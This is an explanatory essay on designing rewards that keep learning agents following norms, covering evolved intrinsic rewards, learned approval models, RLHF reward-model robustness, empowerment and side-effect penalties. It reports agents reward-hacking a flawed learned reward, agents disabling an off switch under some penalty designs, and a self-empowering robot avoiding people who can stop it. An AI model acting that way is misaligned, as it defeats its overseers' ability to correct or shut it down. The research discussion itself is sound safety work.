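Here *h* is the history of one lifetime, in which an agent learns from the reward function *r* in an environment drawn at random from a chosen set. *F* is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and lifetimes. One candidate for *r* is fitness itself, given as a reward whenever it increases. The optimal reward therefore cannot do worse than fitness, and the question is whether it can do better.

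In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on an agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only eating, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The best reward function gave −0.05 at each step when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 although drinking did not directly increase fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. But the useful range of penalties was narrow, and agents with too strong an aversion to thirst drank so much that they ate too little.

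In another experiment, the environment changed halfway through the agent's life. The grid contained two boxes. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. For the first 10,000 steps the boxes were empty, and for the next 10,000 every closed box contained food. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less when the agent was beside a box that had just opened (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they immediately began collecting it at a nearly constant rate, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

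This is the clearest case of an innate value surviving a change in the world, and it depended on the signal being a permanent part of the reward. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping term, which leaves the best policy unchanged, would have helped only if its influence had lasted until the food arrived. But the search had scored complete lifetimes, including the second half, so the value prepared the agent for a change that earlier agents had already been through. If scoring had stopped at step 10,000, every reward function would have had a fitness of 0, and the search would have had no basis for selecting one that encouraged opening boxes.

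Singh and colleagues argue that fitness makes a poor reward because real learners are limited. An agent with unlimited time, full information and a good enough algorithm would find the fittest policy by learning from fitness alone. They demonstrated the effect of one limitation with an agent foraging for worms in three corridors. The agent could detect a worm only when standing on it, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The agent planned as if its current observation were complete, so it expected worms wherever it had once found them.

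| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not tried recently | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating nearly starved, while one that wandered at random did far better. The best reward was mostly for variety, which kept the agent checking all three corridors.

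*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, applies the same reasoning to engineering, with the designer's goals in place of fitness. The designer should give the agent whatever internal rewards best serve those goals, even if the rewards differ from the goals. The most effective signal for upholding a norm may therefore measure something other than compliance. If the parcel robot's cameras often miss doorways, a penalty for stopping near people might prevent more obstructions than a penalty for stopping in doorways.

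A reward that compensates for a weakness can do harm once the weakness is gone. If an engineer gave the foraging agent better eyesight without changing its reward, the agent would still earn most of its reward by varying its actions, even with a worm in plain view. Upgrading an agent can therefore make its innate reward unsuitable, as much as a change in its environment can.

The outer loop can find good reward functions without testing every candidate. Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which evolves small programs, to search for reward functions in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. In the food-and-water world, this found better rewards than the exhaustive search had, and adding irrelevant variables slowed it only a little. Barto (2010) describes a method that calculates how small changes in the reward function would affect fitness and adjusts the function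 accordingly. Both methods reduce the computation needed for the search, but they still optimize the reward function for fitness.

### Evolving a concern for others

None of these agents had to consider anyone else. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* reports experiments at DeepMind on whether an outer search could produce agents that give up some of their own reward for the good of their group. Five agents at a time played one of two games for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, they earned a point for each apple, but apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earned nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back faster where other apples remained nearby, so agents ruined the supply if they quickly picked everything. Players could also fine each other, which took 1 point from the player imposing the fine and 50 from the player receiving it.

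Each agent's total reward was its task reward plus the output of a small neural network, the reward network. Its inputs were running totals of each of the five players' rewards, with older rewards counting less. The reward network could therefore make an agent value other players' success, or dislike earning more or less than they did. During play, reinforcement learning trained each agent's policy on the total reward. More slowly, an evolutionary process copied the more successful agents and made small random changes to the reward networks' weights.

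The experimenters varied how reward networks were assigned and how players were matched. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, which evolved according to that agent's earnings. In another, all five players in a game shared one reward network, drawn from a separate population of networks that evolved according to the group's total earnings. Each player's policy still evolved according to individual earnings. Players were matched either randomly or assortatively, which means that cooperative agents played with other cooperative agents.

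| Reward network | Matching | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random or assortative | Group total near 0 | Group total near 400 |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | About as high as with assortative matching | About as high as with assortative matching |

Individual reward networks evolved to be selfish when agents were matched at random, because an agent that cleaned the aquifer fed its rivals. Assortative matching changed this because cooperators then benefited from each other's efforts, but it had no effect without a reward network. Shared reward networks worked even with random partners and performed as well as a hand-written aversion to inequality from earlier research.

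The reward network's inputs also affected the results, which were generally worse and less stable when the network received predictions of what players would earn instead of what they had recently earned. This is probably because the predictions were unreliable until the agents had learned to make them.

The experiments leave doubts about how well such values would work in other conditions. The evolutionary process copied learned policies as well as reward networks, so it is unclear whether a new agent given only an evolved reward network would learn to cooperate. In Cleanup it was enough for the network to make other players' rewards rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complex function that could discourage others from taking too much. A network evolved in one game might therefore work poorly in the other. The agents also had exact information about every player's rewards, which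 would rarely be available outside a simulation.

### What selection leaves to chance

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, studied how the environment affects the rewards that evolve. As in Ackley and Littman's world, they used no explicit fitness score. Agents needed energy to live and have offspring, and each newborn inherited its parent's reward function with random changes. It did not inherit a policy, so it had to learn how to behave from that reward alone. The reward had two parts:

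reward = *w*_food × food eaten + 0.01 × *w*_act × motor effort

After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in all five runs. The weight on motor effort was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for effort helps newborns by making them move around before they have found any food, although it makes experienced foragers waste energy.

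How much the reward weights evolved depended on how hard it was to survive. In a smaller world where food was dense, the food weight stayed low and the effort weight showed no clear trend, because agents could find enough to eat whatever their reward. The weights barely evolved when all the food lay around the centre. When the cluster of food moved to another corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items, the food weight evolved much as it had with evenly spread food, and the effort weight became mostly negative in all five runs. Repeatedly changing the environment led to a more consistent value here, because agents had to keep learning and the quality of their reward affected how well they did.

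The most worrying result for norms came when Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food that agents could distinguish from normal food. Eating it reduced the agents' energy, yet in most runs they evolved a positive reward for it. They survived because normal food carried a larger reward and provided enough energy to make up for the poison. Selection had corrected the value that mattered most to survival and left a harmful one in place. Similarly, if breaking a norm does little harm to the agent, its innate signal for that norm could be weak, random or even reversed.

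### Values copied from people

Designers can avoid the uncertainties of evolution by taking values from psychology. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, a household agent based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The theory sorts human motives into ten types, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and describes which values tend to conflict, such as stimulation and security.

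Each agent's character is set by a fixed list of weights, one for each value. For every action, the system estimates the gain in each value, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. A language model proposes goals that should bring a high total, a second step checks them for flaws, and a conventional planning program works out the individual actions. An agent might have to choose, for instance, between steadying a vase for security and cleaning up waste for stewardship. The values guide planning directly, without reinforcement learning, so they can affect the agent's first action in a new situation, before any penalty has had time to change a policy.

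Zhang and colleagues report that the agent balanced its values over long periods in a simulated home, while agents that followed instructions or reacted to needs did not. Their measures include how much value the agent gained and how well its behaviour matched its assigned weights. These measures show whether the agent pursued its values, but not whether those values were the right ones.

Hand-picked values can depend on the original environment just as much as evolved ones. Zhang and colleagues reduced Schwartz's ten types of value to seven that suited an agent living alone. They dropped power, tradition, and universalism, which covers care for everyone. Since the home contained no other people, they merged benevolence and conformity into stewardship, which means looking after the environment. These choices are reasonable for an empty house, but if a family moved in, the agent would have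 no separate value for their welfare. With hand-picked values, a reader can at least see what the designers left out.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes copying the mechanisms that produce human social values. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain largely innate circuits that generate rewards, while the cortex and some other regions learn during life. Some of these circuits would underlie drives such as compassion and the desire for approval. If neuroscientists worked out how these drives operate, engineers could write similar reward functions for AI systems that learn in a brain-like way.

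The main difficulty is that genes cannot specify in advance how a particular brain will represent a learned thought such as "my friend is disappointed". The innate circuits must detect it through simpler cues, and Byrnes offers only hypotheses about how they do so. Human social drives also include envy and spite, which a faithful copy would reproduce. Removing them might affect the other drives in ways that are hard to predict. People with much the same drives grow up to follow very different norms, so an agent with humanlike drives would still need a suitable upbringing.

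### When does selection preserve a norm?

Suppose a company runs an outer search for parcel robots and defines fitness as the number of parcels delivered. A robot that waits in doorways delivers 100 parcels a day, while one with an innate aversion to doorways delivers 90. In some buildings, staff switch off any robot that gets in their way, which reduces the first robot's deliveries to 80. If *p* is the share of buildings where staff do this, the first robot delivers 100 − 20*p* parcels on average, so the search favours the aversion only when *p* is above one half. The norm then survives because it increases deliveries, since the fitness measure doesn't include the effect on people in the doorway.

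Suppose a robot with the aversion moves to a building where nobody retaliates. It keeps avoiding doorways, because its reward hasn't changed and doesn't depend on how people react. But it delivers 10 fewer parcels a day than a robot without the aversion, so if the company keeps selecting the robots that deliver the most parcels in the new building, later generations will lose the aversion. An innate signal can therefore persist in one agent after its environment changes and still disappear over later generations.

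The company could prevent this by deducting fitness for each obstruction. If the robot that waits in doorways obstructs 15 people a day and loses 1 point each time, it scores 85 where nobody retaliates, and a robot with the aversion scores higher in every building. The deduction must exceed about 0.67 per obstruction, which brings back the threshold problem from hand-written rewards. The company would also need a reliable count of obstructions, but only during the search.

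The DeepMind results fit this pattern. With random partners and individual fitness, altruism did not benefit the altruist and was not scored, and cooperation in Cleanup failed to evolve. Assortative matching made altruism beneficial to the altruist, while shared reward networks evolved under a score that counted every player's rewards. Even then, the search selected only for the group's total, not for an equal division of the apples. In Harvest the division was very equal under the best shared networks, but in Cleanup it tended to be less equal even when the total was high, because dividing the apples equally was not necessarily the way to get the most.

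Scoring the norm directly also works only for situations that occur in the search. A doorway penalty that evolved in offices may fail in a hospital with curtains, because selection cannot correct errors that never affected the score. A designer can add hospitals, but each new kind of building multiplies the number of lifetimes the search must simulate, and a serious violation that happens once in a million steps may still never occur in the search. If nobody thought to include a norm, the agent would have to acquire a signal for it during its own lifetime, for instance by learning what the people around it approve of.

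## Can an agent adopt a teacher's values and keep them when the teacher leaves?

The parcel robot unlearned its norm about doorways once staff stopped penalising the robot, an effect psychologists call extinction. Children, however, often keep following their parents' rules when no parent is in the room. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval, and that this prediction serves as a reward when the caregivers are away. They built a learning agent that works this way and tested whether it kept what a caregiver had taught it.

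### Predicting the caregiver's approval

The caregiver in this model only gives the agent a number after each action, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. In the first phase, socialisation, the caregiver is present. In the second, the autonomous phase, the caregiver is gone but the agent goes on learning. Its total reward at each step is

*U* = *R*_e + *P* · *R*_s + (1 − *P*) · *R*_i

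Here *R*_e is the reward from the environment, *R*_s is the caregiver's social reward, and *R*_i is the agent's own prediction of that social reward. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. The agent always receives the environment's reward, plus the social reward when the caregiver is present. When the caregiver is absent, it receives its predicted social reward instead, a term that an ordinary agent lacks.

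The predictions come from a neural network, the internal social reward (ISR) model, which takes a state and an action and estimates how much the caregiver would approve. During socialisation the agent stores the social rewards it receives, and training reduces the squared error between these and the network's estimates. Because most steps earn no approval, a network that always predicted 0 would usually be right. To keep the network from learning to do this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner balanced the sizes of reward in each training batch. Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the network's error on unseen examples about tenfold.

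### What happens when approval stops

The environment was a 5-by-5 grid with one green square and three obstacles, all placed at random. In each 20-step episode, the agent could turn on the spot or move forward one square. The environment's only reward signal was a penalty of 0.045 for each move forward. The caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 when the agent reached the green square, and a new random layout then appeared.

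After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. The ordinary agent's performance quickly fell to zero, while the agent with an ISR kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. These results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

The reward values explain the collapse. If the green square is four moves straight ahead, the agent gets 0.4 in approval for reaching it and loses 0.045 per move, for a total of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22, ignoring discounting. Without approval, the same walk is worth −0.18, while turning on the spot carries no penalty. Further training therefore taught the ordinary agent to stay where it was. Once approval stops, further training can weaken any norm that reduces the agent's other rewards in the same way.

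### From one obstacle to five

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then tested whether the ISR could guide learning in unfamiliar grids. They trained agents with the caregiver for 6,000 episodes on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. One group kept its policy frozen, a second trained for another 6,000 episodes on its ISR, and a third, the "oracle", trained on the caregiver's true approval in the new grids. The score was the approval the caregiver would have given over 100 separate test episodes.

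Agents with an ISR scored significantly higher than those with a frozen policy (*p* < 0.05) and did not differ significantly from the oracle (*p* = 0.32). The pattern was similar on a few hand-designed five-obstacle layouts, except one where every agent scored about as high as possible.

With only ten seeds, the test could have missed a modest gap between the ISR and true approval. The agents with an ISR entered the new grids with no better policy than the frozen agents, but did better because they could keep learning there without a teacher.

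Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the ISR might carry over better than the policy because it only has to estimate whether the next step deserves approval, and stepping onto a green square looks much the same with one obstacle as with five. A policy has to produce a whole sequence of moves, and extra obstacles change which sequence works.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about language models. Developers often fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the policy on its scores, although they could train the policy on the preferences directly. Fitting a reward model first cannot add information, and under idealised assumptions both methods lead to the same policy. Yet the two-step method tends to work better in practice. The explanation that held up best in the paper's tests is that checking an answer is often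 simpler than producing one. A limited set of preferences may then be enough to learn the check, and the search for a policy can concentrate on policies that do well under a simple check.

Experiments with language-model agents also support using a separate evaluator. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that training a policy on one task made it worse at others, whereas training a reward model on one task mostly improved results on the others. They trained their main reward model on simulated online shopping, household chores and science experiments, and used it to pick the best of five attempts by an unmodified policy. The average score across nine tasks, six of them new to the reward model, rose from 52.7 to 61.5, although the score on one of the new text games fell from 37.7 to 33.3.

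This reward model estimated how well an attempt would eventually turn out, so its success doesn't show that judging single steps is what matters. It also predicted task success, not approval. The method lets a learned signal improve a frozen policy's behaviour, but only where the agent can make several attempts and discard the bad ones. For example, a parcel robot that obstructs people on four runs before finding a fifth that obstructs nobody has still broken the norm.

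### Learning to help

In another of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder that only the agent could move blocked the second player's path. The second player walked to the green square if a route was open and otherwise stood still. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, the ordinary agent stopped helping, but the agent with an ISR kept clearing paths in new grids.

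A reward for someone else's success can therefore persist after the teacher leaves, at least in this small world. The experiment provides less evidence about sacrifice, because helping required only a few moves from the agent, which had no goal of its own to give up.

The caregiver's timing also made the lesson easier. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a human teacher might more naturally show approval when the agent moves the boulder, since the agent has then done its part. From that feedback, their agent would learn to value moving boulders for its own sake, even boulders in nobody's way. To avoid this, an agent would have to work out why the teacher approved, which the ISR cannot do.

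### When the lesson goes wrong

The ISR failed when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on one twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. The agent had learned to run in loops that the ISR scored highly, a form of reward hacking.

Even small errors can cause this if the agent can repeatedly collect the reward they produce. Suppose the ISR wrongly predicts 0.1 for every forward move around a block of four squares. Each move then gains 0.055 after its penalty. By alternating moves and turns, the agent can make ten such moves in an episode and earn 0.55, as much as it would get from two and a half goals four squares away. These numbers are illustrative because the researchers did not report the size of the errors.

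A reward model can also match its training data closely and still have learned the wrong rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on the true reward in a similar grid world, where the reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They fed the model altered images and found that it output about 1 when no goal was visible and about 0 when one was. This rule matched the true reward during training because the agent hid the goal from view when it reached it.

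When the researchers put two goals in the grid, the model no longer gave a reward of 1 for reaching one of them. A policy trained on the model's rewards still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored slightly higher than not reaching one. But if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goals, the agent would have gone straight to it. The result with five obstacles is open to the same doubt, because the agents' good performance doesn't establish that the ISR had learned what the caregiver was rewarding.

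Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also did not test whether an ISR could teach a new agent, as a company might need it to if it copied one robot's ISR into others. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that a reward function can work for the policy that trained alongside it but fail to train another from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), however, reports that reward functions corrected through feedback could generally train new policies, although performance in a simulated glucose-monitoring task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. An ISR could face the same problem, because it may have to guide an agent for far longer than the caregiver did.

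How long the caregiver should stay is partly a question of cost. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that an agent is ready for independence when

∂*B*/∂*n* < ∂*C*/∂*n*

Here *n* is the amount of social feedback, *B* is the benefit of the ISR it produces, and *C* measures the caregiver's effort and the delay to the agent's independence. The caregiver should leave when one more piece of feedback would add more to *C* than to *B*. *B* is hard to estimate because it depends on situations the agent has not yet met.

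### What the grid worlds leave out

The approved event always looked the same in these experiments. The shift test added obstacles but did not change the green square, so it resembles moving the parcel robot to an office with more furniture rather than to a hospital where curtains replace the doors.

The caregiver was also perfectly consistent. Real supervisors overlook some violations, disagree with one another and sometimes reward the wrong thing, and an ISR trained on their reactions would learn those faults too. The agent also needs to know whether the caregiver is present and paying attention. If a robot blocks a doorway and wrongly assumes that its distracted supervisor is watching, it will record the silence as a social reward of 0, and its ISR will learn that blocking a doorway is acceptable.

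Finally, the agents had no task that conflicted with what they had been taught. If they had been given such a task, the threshold problem of handwritten penalties would return, because even a perfect ISR reproduces the caregiver's approval only at its original strength.

### The comparison with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies a similar idea to language models. Its reward model learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a score *r*. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

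P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*_A / (e^*r*_A + e^*r*_B)

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the comparisons alone don't determine how much an answer is worth relative to other kinds of reward. The ISR, which learns from numerical rewards, has a fixed scale.

Developers typically release the language model without its reward model, so it keeps only the behavior it learned in training, whereas the agent in the grid keeps its ISR in the autonomous phase. Unlike the formula for *U*, language model training also usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model.

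### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Reward models for language judge far more varied situations than an ISR in a grid, and recent tests show that superficial changes can mislead them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the questions and answers in a standard benchmark in ways that should not affect which answer was better. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, correct answers always appeared in a box and wrong ones under a heading. Swapping these formats could cut a model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. Some other changes pushed accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

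The researchers then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the standard way.

| Type of question | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
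| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, including for kinds of alteration the model had not trained on. But on safety, the category closest to norms, the model became less accurate on both unaltered and altered text. The drop there was smaller partly because accuracy on unaltered text was lower.

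New questions are also harder for reward models than familiar ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly on questions from real users that no earlier benchmark had included. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the benchmark's previous version, partly because most questions now have four possible answers instead of two. The best model averaged 84.1 per cent, with 96.7 per cent on safety but only 66.3 per cent on following precise instructions.

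That model did much worse when the right answer depended on what a particular user wanted. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), each question has four answers in different styles and is rewritten so that only one style suits it. A request for a definition of armed robbery might come from someone who needs precise legal wording or from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers. The leader on RewardBench 2 chose the right answer 46.6 per cent of the time, and the best of the 24 systems tested managed 49.27 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The test is indirect evidence about norms, because language models wrote its material and it covers only style, but many norms also require different conduct in different circumstances.

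Whether a separate reward model generalises better than the policy may depend on the kind of shift. When the policy is a language model, a developer can also compute a reward from its own probabilities, by measuring how much more likely training has made an answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward using the same data and starting models. The separate reward models handled paraphrases and translations better, because they depended less on exact wording. When the task changed from general questions to mathematics and code, the rewards computed from the policy's probabilities did as well or better.

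Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the original model's value biases persist. They compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

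In the researchers' own training runs, the gap between the two families narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons to reduce it substantially, and models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. This is another form of incomplete internalisation, in which the learner relies on its earlier values where the teacher did not teach it any.

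A reward model that starts out accurate can become unreliable as the policy changes, because it learns from earlier policies' answers but has to score the current policy's answers. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse this mismatch mathematically as a separate source of error, alongside the error from a limited sample of prompts and answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) addresses the mismatch by continually adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers. In its experiments, this sped up training and improved results on a separate test set.

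Developers can also keep the policy away from inputs unfamiliar to the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, although larger reward models were less affected. This stage of training was therefore restricted to prompts from the reward model's own data. An agent working alone in a new building can't choose its situations this way, so it might need its teacher to return occasionally to give feedback on what it now encounters. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's framework allows the caregiver's presence to fade gradually, but they tested only a complete departure.

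## Can a general drive, such as preserving other people's options, replace a list of norms?

All the signals so far depend on somebody writing, selecting or teaching a particular norm. A penalty for blocking doorways does not stop a robot from hemming in a hospital patient's wheelchair against a wall, even though both actions leave somebody with fewer places to go. Some researchers have therefore built agents that preserve people's options in general. Such a drive depends only on which actions lead to which situations, and every environment has that structure, so nobody has to rewrite the drive when the environment changes. But the robot still needs an accurate model of what people can do in the new place.

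### Measuring options in bits

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence its own future situation. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is a channel capacity, the engineer's term for the most information a communication line can carry. The agent's actions are the message, and its later situation is what arrives at the other end:

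*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

*s* is the present state, *A* is a sequence of actions of fixed length, and *S*′ is the state after those actions. *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that *S*′ provides about *A*. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, although it would never choose to jump.

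When every action has a predictable outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations someone can reach. A person who can walk to 8 cells of a floor plan has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the parcel robot parks in the doorway and leaves only 2 cells within reach, the person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A cell counts only once, even if two routes lead to it. Unpredictable outcomes also lower empowerment. If a person has two moves and each is equally likely to lead to either of two cells, the person has 0 bits, because the choice of move makes no difference.

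A designer could subtract *w* points from the robot's reward for each bit by which it reduces somebody's options. Parking in the doorway earns the robot about 1.25 points and takes 2 bits from the person, so *w* must exceed about 0.62 to deter it. Once urgent parcels are worth 30 points, *w* must exceed about 1.87. This penalty therefore has the same threshold problem as handwritten ones, but it grows with the obstruction. If the robot reduces a person's options from 64 cells to 2, which is 5 bits, it loses 5*w* points.

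### A substitute for Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani doubt that a robot could interpret words such as "harm" reliably. They propose three versions of empowerment that capture some of the same intentions:

- Human empowerment, the influence of a person's actions on what that person later senses, takes the place of the law against harm.
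- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the influence of the person's actions on what the robot later senses, takes the place of obedience.
- The robot's own empowerment takes the place of self-preservation, since a broken robot has none.

In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, opening a gap for them, and low when the robot stands close enough to get in their way. A robot maximizing this quantity would shield the person and keep its distance without a rule about lasers or personal space. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. This raises transfer empowerment because the person can steer the robot. The person might also learn to use certain movements as commands.

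The three quantities can conflict. When the simulated robot shuts down near people, a person gains control over it in the same area where its own empowerment falls. A robot that gives much weight to its own empowerment would avoid the people who can stop it. Unlike Asimov's ranking, a weighted sum does not settle such conflicts. Salge and Polani describe a computer-game companion, driven by such a sum, that saved itself before rescuing the player, who had more health left. They present their proposal as a heuristic secondary to the robot's main job, and do not claim that it fully accounts for ethical behaviour.

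### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty discourages the agent from changing what is possible, and leaves its task reward to justify the changes the job requires:

total reward = task reward − β × *d*(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designer uses for comparison, *d* measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define *d* as the average loss of reachability over all states:

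*d* = average over *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

The reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) is γ^*n* if the agent needs *n* steps to get from *x* to *y*, and 0 if it cannot get there. Gains in reachability do not count toward the penalty. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it reached its maximum at the first irreversible act.

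The two penalties led to different behavior in a small grid where a box blocked the agent's way. Any push was irreversible. The quicker route required pushing the box into a corner, and the longer one required pushing it sideways, which left it movable. Agents with the older penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability learned the longer route.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent estimates how well it could pursue each one. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the usual Q-learning estimate for action *a* in state *s*, with auxiliary function *i* as the reward. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

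penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent receives its task reward minus λ times a scaled penalty, which is the penalty divided by the sum of the auxiliary goals' values if the agent does nothing. For example, if two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 when the agent does nothing, and 4 and 8 when it pushes a crate, the penalty is 6 + 2 = 8. Dividing by 16 gives 0.5, so with λ at 0.67 the push lowers the agent's reward by about 0.34.

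The penalty counts increases in *Q*ᵢ as well as decreases to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the agent loses the ability to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises every *Q*ᵢ compared with doing nothing. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which still builds on the method, gives a more general reason: penalizing absolute change helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The disadvantage, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that the agent is also penalized for improvements.

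Both methods measure what the agent itself can still achieve. The parcel robot can drive out of the doorway at any time, so parking there has little effect on which states it can reach. Without discounting, relative reachability penalises only irreversible changes, so it might not penalise the parking at all. These penalties therefore deal better with damage than with obstruction.

### The choice of baseline

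Using the starting state as the baseline penalises an agent for every change in the world, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish would put many states out of reach, so agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took it off the belt, although this did not help them reach their goal.

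The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the agent has no reason to interfere with the customer, who would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the baseline can also reward an agent for undoing what it was rewarded for achieving. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

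Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives a penalty once for saving the vase and no penalty for leaving it alone afterwards. To catch delayed damage, such as from placing a vase on a moving belt, the agent also uses a model to predict what would follow if it did nothing from then on.

The tests used five small grids and randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet headed for a person. It passed all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for absolute change. It put the vase back with the inaction baseline, and it disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses. Relative reachability, as originally designed, failed both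 of those tests. The agent that passed all five tests used a perfect model of its world to plan, whereas a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent able to pursue one goal tends to be able to pursue others. If so, designers would not need to guess which goals will matter in a new environment, but the evidence is limited because the experiments used small grids.

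The stepwise baseline also has faults. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. The 2018 paper describes a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it.

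Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. People want the agent to do only the first, but a comparison with inaction doesn't distinguish them, so the designer still has to decide which effects the agent should reverse.

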